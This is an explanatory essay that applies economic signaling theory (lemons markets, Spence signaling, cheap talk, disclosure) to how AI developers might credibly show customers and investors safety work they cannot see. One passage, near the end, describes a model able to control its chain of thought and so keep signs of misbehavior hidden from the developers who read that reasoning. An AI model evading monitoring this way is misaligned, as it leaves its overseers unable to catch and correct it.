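# How AI developers can credibly signal safety that customers and investors cannot see

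## Why customers and investors cannot see how safe a developer is

AI developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train large AI models and sell access to them. Their customers range from individuals with monthly subscriptions to banks and hospitals that build a model into their own services, and their investors fund the training. Both groups have reasons to prefer a developer that takes safety seriously, but neither can easily check which developers do. Economists call this asymmetric information, meaning that one side of a market knows more about what it is selling than the other side can find out. They use the word "signal" for something the better-informed side does so that the other side can infer what it cannot observe.

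A customer learns a good deal about a model by using it. Within a few weeks, an insurance company that uses one for its help desk knows how often it refuses reasonable requests, how often it invents a policy clause, whether it is rude to callers and how reliably it runs. But the customer doesn't see much of the developer's safety work. The developer's researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intended, including when nobody is checking. Its engineers monitor what models do inside the company. Its security staff guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Before a release, someone decides whether the test results justify delaying the launch. The help desk would run much the same whether the developer had done all this well or hardly at all. Unobservable safety is safety work whose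 quality a customer or investor cannot judge from using the product.

Investors can judge a developer's safety little better than customers can. They read the accounts and meet the executives, but a safety budget does not show whether the safety work is any good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, found that policymakers also have limited access to information about how developers test their models and monitor emerging risks, and that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on developers, found that as of January 2026 no mechanism existed to confirm with confidence that the companies' safety and security claims were accurate. Outsiders could take each company at its word or judge it by unreliable cues, such as how trustworthy its leaders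 seemed.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. In car repair, a typical example, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

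An AI model does not belong wholly to any one of these classes. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a review of economic research on how buyers gather information, recommends classifying a good's attributes rather than the whole good. The attributes of an AI service can be classified roughly as follows.

| What the buyer wants to know | Class | How the buyer finds out |
|---|---|---|
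| Price and permitted uses | Search | Reads the terms before signing |
| Refusals, tone, downtime | Experience | Uses the model |
| Accuracy where the buyer can check the answer | Experience | Compares answers with known facts |
| Accuracy where the buyer cannot check the answer | Credence | Seldom does |
| Resistance to deliberate misuse | Experience for buyers with skilled testers, credence for the rest | Attacks the model, or hires someone who can |
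| Alignment research, internal monitoring, security of weights, release decisions | Credence | Relies on disclosure, or learns after an accident |

Even accuracy is hard to judge. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out that users often cannot verify the quality of an AI system before or after using it, and they build an experimental market around this problem.

When serious accidents are rare, even years without one are only weak evidence that a developer is careful, because most careless developers would also have avoided one so far. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year and a careful one has a 0.5% chance, and a customer starts out thinking the two equally likely. After one year without an incident, the customer should put the chance that the developer is careful at 50.4%. After ten such years, it is still only about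 54%.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) shows that a market for credence goods can keep experts honest without further help under three conditions. First, customers must be alike. Second, diagnosis and repair must be so closely linked that the customer in effect stays with one expert. Third, either the customer must be able to verify which treatment the expert provided, as when a mechanic puts the replaced part in the trunk of the car, or a liability rule must protect the customer from a treatment that is inadequate for the problem. Every earlier model of credence goods reviewed in the paper assumed verification or liability in some form.

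When safety is unobservable, it is doubtful that customers can check a developer's work or hold the developer liable for it. A developer cannot hand over last month's monitoring the way a mechanic can hand over a replaced part. Liability is also unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it uncertain whether existing rules can deal with AI harms, because a harm is hard to trace to a design choice and because developers, application builders and users share the responsibility. The reassuring results about mechanics therefore do not carry over to AI developers without substantial additional mechanisms.

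### Hidden type and hidden action

A developer can hide both its type and its actions. Its type consists of facts already true when the customer signs, such as whether it has a competent security team or whether its managers would delay a launch over a bad test result. Hidden actions come after the customer has paid, such as cutting the monitoring staff or shortening testing from three weeks to one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note the same two possibilities among repair experts, whose ability may be private information and whose effort at diagnosis may be unobservable. Economists usually discuss hidden types under adverse selection and hidden actions under moral hazard.

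Outsiders need different evidence to judge a developer's current staff and procedures than to judge its future conduct. An inspection in March can establish that a developer has good people and sound procedures, but not what it will do in September, when a rival has just released a better model. To judge that, outsiders need either continuing observation or some penalty that would deter the developer from cutting corners.

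The worked examples from here on use two types of developer that outsiders cannot tell apart. A careful developer has invested in unobservable safety, and a careless developer has not. This is a large simplification, since a company can stop being careful.

### How careful developers lose out

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) analyzed markets in which only the sellers know the quality of what they sell. His example was used cars, where a "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a lemon, so both sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars for sale are lemons.

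The car example can be adapted to AI developers. Buyers who could tell the two apart would value a careful developer's service at 100 and a careless one's at 60. The careful service costs 85 to supply, because research, monitoring and security cost money, and the careless one costs 50. Both are worth supplying, since the careful service is worth 15 more than it costs and the careless one 10 more. If buyers could see quality, each service would sell at a price between its cost and its value.

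If buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, they will pay no more than the average value of a service. When a share *q* of developers is careful, that average is 100*q* + 60(1 − *q*), or 60 + 40*q*. With half the developers careful, the price is 80, so the careful ones lose 5 on every sale and leave. Buyers notice that only careless developers remain, and the price drops to 60. Careful developers can break even only if *q* is at least 62.5%, the share at which 60 + 40*q* reaches 85.

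| Share of careful developers | Price buyers will pay | Careful developer's margin | Careless developer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92 | 7 | 42 |
| 62.5% | 85 | 0 | 35 |
| 60% | 84 | −1 | 34 |
| 50% | 80 | −5 | 30 |
| 0% | 60 | none left | 10 |

This is adverse selection, in which better sellers leave a market because buyers cannot tell sellers apart and so pay only for average quality. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, states the general rule that better sellers leave whenever their own valuation of the good exceeds the buyers' average valuation. The 62.5% figure is, if anything, generous, because it assumes that buyers will pay the full average value of a gamble, and buyers who dislike risk would pay less.

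With many grades of quality, the market can collapse entirely. In one of Akerlof's examples, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, each owner values a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* (up to 2), owners offer only cars of quality *p* or below, so the average car on sale has quality *p*/2. Buyers value that car at only three quarters of *p*, so they refuse to pay *p*. Nothing sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

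Careful developers make a profit in the first row of the table, but hidden action can erase it. In that row, five developers of equal size, four of them careful, sell at 92. If one of the four drops safety work that buyers cannot observe, its costs fall by 35. Even if buyers learn that only three careful developers remain, but not which ones, the price falls by just 8, to 84. The developer that dropped its safety work now earns 34 per sale instead of 7, while the three that stayed careful each lose 1 per sale. Akerlof made the general point that when buyers judge by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the sellers as a group, and very little goes to the one who supplied it.

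The used-car example only partly fits the AI market. Developers are few and famous, and customers choose among them largely on price and on what the models can do, both of which they can see. Trade in AI is therefore unlikely to disappear as it does in the used-car example. A careful developer that cannot earn back its safety spending is more likely to cut that spending than to go out of business, which puts safety work at risk rather than the market.

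Markets also develop defenses, and Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing among them. A brand name works because a disappointed customer can buy less next time. That threat gives a developer a reason to keep its help-desk model polite, but much less reason to secure its weights, because customers have to notice a failure before they can punish it. The other solution is a costly signal, in which the careful developer does something that a careless one would find too burdensome to copy.

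### What each audience wants to know

Customers mostly want to know whether the model will harm them, for example by giving their staff bad advice, leaking their files, or deleting a database while working on its own. The values of 100 and 60 in the example reflect only this kind of harm. Investors want to know about losses to the developer from lawsuits, fines, departing customers, or a regulator blocking a release. If a developer runs a 2% yearly risk of an incident that would cost it $10 billion, its owners face an expected loss of $200 million a year, whether or not any customer is harmed.

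Customers' and investors' concerns only partly overlap. If a competitor or a foreign government steals a model's weights, investors lose part of what they paid for, while customers may notice nothing. If a model gives a small clinic confident but wrong advice, the clinic suffers at once, while investors are affected only if the clinic sues or the story spreads. A developer can therefore satisfy one group with evidence that is of little use to the other.

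### Harm to people outside the sale

Customers and investors have little reason to pay for protecting strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that lets people make intimate images of someone without consent. The person harmed is neither a customer nor a shareholder. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction that produced it.

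Better information does not remove an externality. Suppose a further piece of safety work would cost the developer 20 per customer and would spare the customer harm worth 5 and strangers harm worth 50. Even if everyone could see perfectly whether the developer had done the work, the customer would pay only 5 extra. The developer would lose 15 by doing it and so would not do it, although the work would leave the world better off by 35. By informing buyers, signaling can help a careful developer collect the 100 that its service is worth to them, but it cannot make them pay to prevent harm to other people.

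Some customers care about strangers and will pay a little to protect them. Liability is a stronger incentive, because when a developer must compensate victims, its investors bear the loss. But liability for AI is uncertain, and competition discourages caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

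*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a model of a supply chain to show that safety can fall short even between businesses that deal with each other directly. One upstream provider sells a language model to several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. In the basic version of the supply-chain model, the provider loses nothing directly.

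Events in the model run in a fixed order. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, then each firm bargains with it over the access fee. The firms next decide how much safety training to add themselves, and finally they compete for consumers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider trains on, and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because they suit the firm's task less well than the firm's own data. The parameter *b* sets the size of the accident costs that more data can reduce, β sets how quickly those costs fall, and *a* represents the costs that no amount of data removes.

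The provider suffers no accidents itself, but it has a motive to invest in safety because a safer model saves the firms money and they will pay more for it. However, it collects only part of that saving. Under a subscription fee, its share equals its bargaining power. Suppose that share is half, and some safety work would cost the provider 60 and save the firms 100 in total. The provider expects to recover only 50, so it does not do the work. The firms would make up the difference if they acted together, but each negotiates its own fee, and only after the provider has decided whether to invest.

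Tsoy claims only that the provider may underinvest. Competition has the opposite effect on the firms, which generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because part of each firm's gain comes from its rivals. A more convincing signal would change nothing in this model because nobody in it lacks information. Each firm already knows how much the provider has invested when they bargain.

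In Tsoy's model, shifting part of the firms' existing liability to the provider does not change safety investment, because the provider passes the cost back through higher fees. Adding new liability raises investment if extra safety work can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits and may reduce investment.

Tsoy's model also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, the harms that worry safety researchers most. It covers only lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data grow. His main measure of welfare does not count the harm that accidents do to consumers, though an appendix adds it. If someone stole an AI model's weights and used them to attack a power grid, the damage would not appear among a travel agency's accident costs, so no one in a market like the one he describes would bargain over how to prevent it.

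## What separates a costly signal from cheap talk

Careful developers want customers and investors to know that they are careful. Saying so does not help, because a careless developer can say the same thing. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when an action can convince people even though an announcement would not.

### Spence's model of hiring

In Spence's model, an employer has to set a wage before knowing how productive an applicant will be, and sees only the applicant's outward characteristics. Some of these, such as age, are beyond the applicant's control, and Spence called them indices. He used "signal" only for characteristics that an applicant can change at some cost, such as education.

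The applicant, who knows his or her own ability, sends the signal, and the employer receives it. The employer starts with beliefs about how productive people with each level of education are and offers wages to match. Each applicant then picks the level of education whose wage most exceeds its cost, which includes time and effort as well as fees. After hiring, the employer learns how productive the new staff are and adjusts its beliefs, so the next applicants face different wages. The process reaches an equilibrium when experience no longer contradicts the employer's beliefs.

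In Spence's example, a less productive worker produces 1 and a more productive worker produces 2. Education doesn't change what either produces, but *y* units of it cost the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker only *y*/2. Suppose the employer believes that only workers with at least *y*\* units are the more productive ones, and so pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Workers will then get either *y*\* units or none, because any other amount adds cost without raising the wage.

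Reaching the education threshold *y*\* earns a worker a raise of 1, but it costs less productive workers *y*\* and more productive workers *y*\*/2. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, the cost exceeds the raise for less productive workers but not for more productive ones, so only the more productive workers get the education and the employer's belief turns out to be correct.

The result depends on the signal costing the better type less. If education cost both groups the same, they would also face the same wages, so they would make the same choice. Even a difference in cost is not always enough. Spence imagined education that came only in blocks of one or three units. One unit would not set the productive workers apart, and three would cost them more than the raise they would get.

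### A signal that only the careful developer sends

The same reasoning applies to the two AI developers. Buyers will pay 100 for the service if they believe its developer is careful and 60 if they believe it is careless. The careful developer has already spent the money on safety. Suppose either developer can submit to a demanding inspection of its security and monitoring. The inspection would cost the careful developer 10 per sale, because its procedures and records already exist. It would cost the careless developer 50 per sale, because it would have to build them in a hurry or fake them.

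| Developer | Keeps without the signal | Keeps with the signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 100 − 10 = 90 | Sends it |
| Careless | 60 | 100 − 50 = 50 | Does not send it |

The table leaves out the cost of supplying the service, which each developer pays either way. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) gives the condition that the gain in price must be at least what the signal costs the better type and at most what it costs the worse type. Here 10 ≤ 40 ≤ 50, so the outcome is separating, meaning that the two types act differently and buyers can tell them apart. If the inspectors grew lax and a careless developer could pass for 30, it would gain 10 by imitating the careful one. The result would be a pooling outcome, in which both submit to inspection and buyers learn nothing from it.

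A signal can keep careful developers in a market that they would otherwise leave. When half the developers were careful and nobody could tell which, the price was 80 and the careful ones lost 5 on every sale. With the inspection, they receive 100 per sale, pay 85 to supply the service and 10 for the inspection, and make 5.

But the careless developer, selling at 60 with costs of 50, makes 10. A developer that had not yet spent anything on safety would therefore do better to stay careless. The signal in this example rewards developers that are already careful, but it doesn't make it worthwhile for others to become careful. For that, it would have to cost a careful developer less than 5. A signal's low cost to careful developers therefore matters, as well as its high cost to careless ones.

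Spence also found that signaling can waste a lot of money. An inspection that cost the careful developer 35 instead of 10 would separate the two types just as well, so the extra 25 would buy no more information. Signaling can even leave both types of developer worse off. If 80% of developers are careful and nobody signals, every developer sells at 92. If the careful ones signal at a cost of 10, they keep 90 and the careless ones get 60. No careful developer gains by stopping on its own, because buyers would assume it was careless and pay it only 60.

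The same costs can also support a pooling outcome. If buyers ignore inspections, no developer has a reason to undergo one, and buyers never see evidence that would change their minds. Developers may even all pay for a signal that conveys nothing. Suppose half the developers are careful, a glossy safety report costs any of them 10, and buyers assume that a developer without one is careless. Each developer then publishes a report and keeps 70, because it would get only 60 without one. Spence described job requirements that persist in this way even though employers learn nothing from them.

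Spence's model assumes that employers eventually see how productive their staff are and correct their mistakes. This assumption fits unobservable safety badly, because an AI customer seldom finds out whether the developer guarded its weights well. Customers could go on trusting a signal long after careless developers had learned to copy it, or go on ignoring a good one.

AI developers also differ from Spence's job applicants, who are numerous and enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. Developers are few and sell to the same customers year after year, so concern for their reputation can deter some of the false claims that signaling costs deter in his model, at least where outsiders eventually discover them.

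### Why burning money proves little

Publicly burning money would not separate careful developers from careless ones, because any amount would cost both the same and bring both the same gain. Suppose buyers took it as proof of care, and this was worth 40 per sale to either type of developer. Both would burn 30 per sale to get it, and neither would burn 45. An advertising campaign about safety comes close to this case, since a television station charges both types the same rate.

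An action that costs everyone the same can still separate two types if one of them expects a larger benefit from it, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) point out in *Undermining Mental Proof*. A careful developer, for example, might expect to charge the higher price for longer because it is less likely to have an accident that ends the premium.

This advantage is likely to be small when safety is unobservable. Suppose, as before, that a careful developer has a 0.5% chance of an accident each year and a careless one has a 2% chance, and that an accident ends the extra 40 for good. Over ten years, with one sale a year to each customer, the careful developer can expect about 391 in extra revenue per customer and the careless one about 366. To discourage imitation, the careful developer would have to burn at least 366 per customer, leaving it with about 25 at most.

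The type of sender that a signal is meant to screen out can also be the one that benefits more from being trusted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one, since trust gives it time until it can dominate the others, so it would match any sum the restrained state burned to prove its intentions. A developer that planned to dismiss its safety staff once it had signed some large contracts would have a similar motive, though on a much smaller scale.

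### When talk is informative

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) defines cheap talk as claims that have no direct cost, do not bind the speaker and cannot be verified by listeners. A developer's statement that it takes safety seriously meets all three conditions.

Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying to a company with one demanding job and one undemanding job. If she would prefer the demanding job when her ability is high and the undemanding one when it is low, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her about her ability. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will say that she is able in either case, and the company will learn nothing from her answer.

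An AI developer sometimes has good reason to answer a customer honestly. If a hospital asks which of two models suits its records system, the wrong choice would soon lead to complaints and a cancelled contract. But every developer wants customers to think its safety work is good, and customers cannot observe that work. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) concludes that the ethical principles AI companies adopt may reveal nothing about how the companies will behave, and recommends looking for signals that are hard to send unless they are true.

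Between full agreement and full conflict, talk can be partly informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows a number and a listener who acts on what the speaker reports. They showed that the speaker in effect reports only a range in which the number lies, and that the report is more informative the closer the two sides' preferences are. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem itself was right.)

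In the usual version of the model, applied to AI safety, a developer's safety is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and each developer would most like customers to think it 5 points safer than it is. At best, customers can then learn which of three ranges a developer falls in: 0 to about 13, 13 to 47, or 47 to 100. They will assume the middle of the range, which is about 7, 30 or 73. A developer at 10 would like them to believe 15, but the closest belief it can produce is 7, so it truthfully reports the lowest range. Because the ranges are broad, even the smallest exaggeration available is too large to be attractive. If developers want to exaggerate by 25 points or more, customers learn nothing from what they say.

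A developer might have reason to limit its exaggeration if a very high reputation for safety attracted hospitals and power companies whose losses it would have to cover. Without such a limit, it would want customers to think it as safe as possible, and in this model customers learn nothing from what it says. Where interests do partly align, burning money can widen the range of what a speaker can convey, as Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 2000 (cited in Kartik 2005, *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*).

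People are somewhat more honest than these models assume. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk to each other did better than theory allows, and they suggest that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. An engineer's candid remark about a company's testing may therefore deserve some weight, and probably more than a press release that several departments have edited.

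A statement also stops being cheap talk once somebody can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the cheap-talk tradition of Crawford and Sobel with another in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. "We have a strong security team" belongs to the first. A signed inspection report that customers can confirm with the inspector is closer to the second, although the developer may still choose which reports to show.

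### Speaking to customers and investors at once

Developers usually speak in public, so customers and investors hear the same statements. Farrell and Gibbons found that a second audience can make a speaker more honest or less honest. Suppose a developer says whether it would hold back a finished model that failed a safety test. Customers like developers that would hold it back, but investors dislike the delay. The made-up numbers below show what a developer gains or loses by telling the truth instead of lying.

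| What the developer would do | Truth told to customers | Truth told to investors | Truth told to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the model back | +30 | −20 | +10 |
| Release it anyway | −15 | +20 | +5 |

A developer that would release the model anyway does better by lying if it talks only to customers. Admitting the truth would leave it only 15 worse off, because customers it deceived would leave after the release. A developer that would hold the model back has a reason to lie when it talks only to investors. Each developer does better by telling the truth when it speaks to both audiences at once, so both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants bond raters to think it profitable and its labor union to think it poor.

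This result is fragile. If the amount at stake with investors rose from 20 to 40, the developer that would hold back its model would do better to say it wouldn't, and neither audience could rely on public statements.

A second audience can also keep a developer from speaking honestly to the first. A developer might tell a clinic in private that its model is not ready to suggest diagnoses, since both would suffer if the clinic used it that way, but refuse to say so in public because investors would mark down its shares. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. This problem gives developers a legitimate reason to share some safety findings confidentially.

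Having to address both customers and investors does little to keep a developer honest when it simply claims to be careful. Customers want to avoid harm and investors want to avoid losses from accidents, so a careless developer is tempted to tell both that it is careful. Its incentives to mislead the two groups differ only where safety visibly costs money.

### Four kinds of cost

Because words alone are such limited evidence, the kinds of cost a developer can attach to them matter. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied four types of costly signal to AI. The types come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), a paper on how states make their threats believable. Scholars of international relations had already distinguished sunk costs from tied hands. Quek noticed that these differ in when the sender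 incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost, and that two of the four possible combinations were missing.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
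| Installment | Over time | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in more interpretable models |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This fits tied hands well but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. It also leaves out Spence's condition that the signal cost a worse sender more than a better one, so each of the four types of signal needs to be checked against that condition.

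A tied-hands signal can easily meet this condition. Suppose a developer promises to test every model before release and would lose the equivalent of 100 per sale if outsiders caught it breaking the promise. If a careful developer has a 10% chance of breaking it and a careless one a 50% chance, and outsiders catch every breach, the promise costs them 10 and 50 on average, as in the inspection example. If outsiders catch only one breach in five, the expected costs fall to 2 and 10, and a careless developer will make the promise to gain 40. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that companies have followed through on voluntary pledges unevenly, so detection is a practical worry.

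Reducible costs can have the same effect without anyone catching a breach. Researchers call a model interpretable when they can follow how it arrives at its outputs. Suppose making a model more interpretable costs any developer 50 per sale. A careful developer uses what it learns to find faults early and saves 40, while a careless developer never looks and saves nothing, so their net costs are again 10 and 50. For this to work, outsiders must be able to see that the developer made the investment, and the investment must have little value for anything other than safety. If interpretable models were also cheaper to improve, careless developers would invest in them too. Spence made this point about education, which may stop working as a signal if it is so productive that everyone wants it.

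Sunk costs are the weakest of the four signals when careful and careless developers pay the same amount. A testing laboratory, for example, costs about the same for either to build, and even an empty one can impress outsiders. It is a better signal if careful developers can build it for less because they already employ people who know how.

Installment costs, which a developer pays over time, give outsiders repeated chances to see whether it is still paying. A developer that delays releasing a finished model, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022, also loses more revenue the longer it waits. But a developer can often stop paying. Quek observes that a sender may then also need to tie its hands, for example by signing a contract that makes ending the payments expensive.

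Quek tested how people respond to the four types of costly signal in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war over territory and sent a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a low cost made the threat no more believable than no cost, but a high cost made it much more believable. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low.

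These participants judged an invented war threat between unnamed countries, so the results are a weak guide to how a bank chooses an AI supplier. Still, they suggest that small gestures may do little for a developer. An earlier experiment by Quek shows that even an honest, costly signal can fail because receivers don't act on it. Participants he had assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal carried information, but receivers backed down equally often with or without it.

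### The case for research on better signals

Most of the signals described so far require a developer to reveal something. CSET warns that this can conflict with privacy and security. A developer that let outsiders inspect every detail of how it protects its weights would make the weights easier to steal.

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the US election of November 2024, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that this problem needs its own program of research and trials. He calls an AI system, or an organization that develops or uses one, "benign" if it poses no significant danger to third parties. His standard therefore covers people whom customers and investors have little reason to protect.

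According to Brundage, outsiders would need high confidence in three things. The first is that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves take technology they could use to cause one. The second is that its statements about its risks, its safeguards, and how people use its technology are complete and accurate. The third is that it has no current plan to harm others deliberately, and that if this changed, visible signs would appear early enough for others to respond. When he wrote, he judged that no testing before a model's release had come close to this standard.

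He gives two main reasons the task is hard. A general-purpose technology has both harmful and harmless uses, and the evidence that would reassure outsiders may expose trade secrets, private data or security measures. Inspection can fail even for cars, a much narrower product, as Volkswagen's emissions scandal showed. But he also finds encouraging precedents. Rival states have inspected each other's nuclear weapons sites, and inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without giving away the owners' secrets.

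His plan begins with working out what information outsiders need. Neutral auditors could then confirm some claims without passing on all the evidence. Governments would keep track of large concentrations of computing power, since reassurance about a developer's known projects means little if it could be running a secret one. He also proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims, modeled on the rewards the US Securities and Exchange Commission offers for reports of financial fraud. Public trials would show whether the methods work, much as American and Soviet scientists once jointly tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. He would start with companies and leave militaries for later.

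Brundage thinks this is urgent because a developer's competitors are a third audience. A company that cannot tell whether its rivals are taking precautions has a reason to cut its own to keep up. If it could see that they were being careful, it could be careful too without fear of falling behind. This seems right but incomplete, because a company might also respond to a cautious rival by racing ahead of it. Brundage concedes that a decisive signal may require a developer to give up more freedom of action than it is willing to.

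In the inspection example, the research he wants would lower the careful developer's cost of 10 without lowering the careless developer's cost of 50. It would also help give developers a reason to become careful in the first place, which required a signal costing less than 5.

### Four tests for a safety signal

The theory leads to four questions that a customer or investor can ask about anything a developer does to show that it is safe.

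1. Does the action cost a careless developer more? This is Spence's condition, and without it buyers learn little, however much the developer spends. The cost can be money, lost revenue, legal exposure or embarrassment. If a careless developer cannot perform the action at any price, so much the better. The answer can change over time, for instance when AI makes it cheap to write a convincing safety document.

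2. Does it bear on unobservable safety? Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because the ability that makes it cheap to acquire may be irrelevant to the work. A model that rarely invents facts is good evidence of skilled engineers. It is poor evidence that the developer guards its weights or would delay a launch after a bad test.

3. Can the receiver check it? Customers must be able to establish that the developer really did what it describes, either themselves or through somebody they have reason to trust. As the example of the testing promise showed, a penalty of 100 deters a careless developer if outsiders catch every breach and fails to deter it if they catch one in five. What a large bank can check with its own security staff may be beyond an individual subscriber.

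4. Is it expensive to reverse? Standard signaling models assume that the sender's type stays fixed, but Patell and Guest point out that a state's intentions can change with its leaders or as its power grows. The same can happen to a company that replaces its chief executive or falls behind a rival. Passing an inspection does not stop a developer from dismissing its security team afterwards. A contract that entitles customers to compensation if it does so would still bind the developer's new managers.

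## Published safety research and system cards

AI developers publish evidence about their safety work mainly in research papers and system cards. A system card describes how the developer tested a new model, what risks the tests found and which safeguards the developer added. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces the format to the model card, originally a short document listing a model's intended uses, test data and limitations. A system card now also serves as the developer's public case for releasing the model.

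A published test result can convince buyers without being a costly signal. Economists call this disclosure. In the inspection example, a careless developer avoided inspection because passing would have cost it 50 per sale. With published results, the careless developer has no good result to publish. As long as readers would catch a forgery, publishing can set the careful developer apart even if it costs nothing.

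### Why silence should mean the worst

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, showed that voluntary disclosure can in theory reveal the quality of every seller, including those that would rather hide it. Suppose five developers offer services that informed buyers would value at 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60. Each has test results that prove its value, publishing them is free, and nobody can fake them. If all five stay silent, buyers pay the average, 80. The best developer therefore publishes to get 100. Buyers now pay the silent developers only 75, the average value of the remaining four. The next developer publishes to get 90, which lowers the price for the other three to 70. This continues until only the developer worth 60 is silent, and buyers can infer its value.

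| Values of the silent developers | Price a silent developer gets | What the best of them gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 90, 80, 70, 60 | 75 | 15 |
| 80, 70, 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 70, 60 | 65 | 5 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |

Eventually only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers rightly assume the worst of a developer that publishes nothing. This process, usually called unraveling, would solve adverse selection without the waste that signaling can involve.

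Even a modest cost of publishing stops the process partway. If a system card cost 12 per sale, the top two developers would still publish, because they would keep 88 and 78. The developer worth 80 would keep only 68 if it published. It would earn more by staying silent like the two below it, because buyers would pay each of the three 70.

### Where AI departs from the theory

Unraveling requires buyers to know that the evidence exists. Suppose instead that each of the five developers has only a 50% chance of having run the relevant test. A silent developer may be hiding a bad result or may have no result, so buyers pay about 76 for its model. A developer whose test showed its model to be worth 60 can stay silent and receive 16 more than it would if buyers knew about the test.

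Outsiders often cannot tell which results an AI developer has, and some important tests don't exist yet when a model is released. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of short posts on LessWrong, gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read this reasoning to catch misbehavior, and a model that can control it may be able to keep signs of misbehavior out of it. Nobody outside Google knew about this ability at release because the benchmark that measures it did not exist, so customers had little reason to hold Google's silence against the company.

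An established format makes missing disclosures easier to notice. Investors expect a stock prospectus to list a company's risks, and now that system cards are customary, journalists notice when one is late. In 2025 Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan quoted an AI governance expert who called the document "meager" and "worrisome". Buyers who reasoned as the theory assumes would have treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as the worst model on the market until the report appeared, but Google evidently either didn't expect that reaction or wasn't concerned about it.

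Buyers also have to be able to read what developers publish. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it launched in June 2026, is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the document. The 2025 Claude 4 card had 124 pages. The bibliography of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists four other Anthropic cards from 2026. A bank can pay someone to read all this, but an individual subscriber will read the summary at most. Samadi warns that readers may remember a summary label and forget how the developer arrived at it. In the GPT-4o card, for example, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk "medium" because the model scored medium on persuasion and lower in the other categories.

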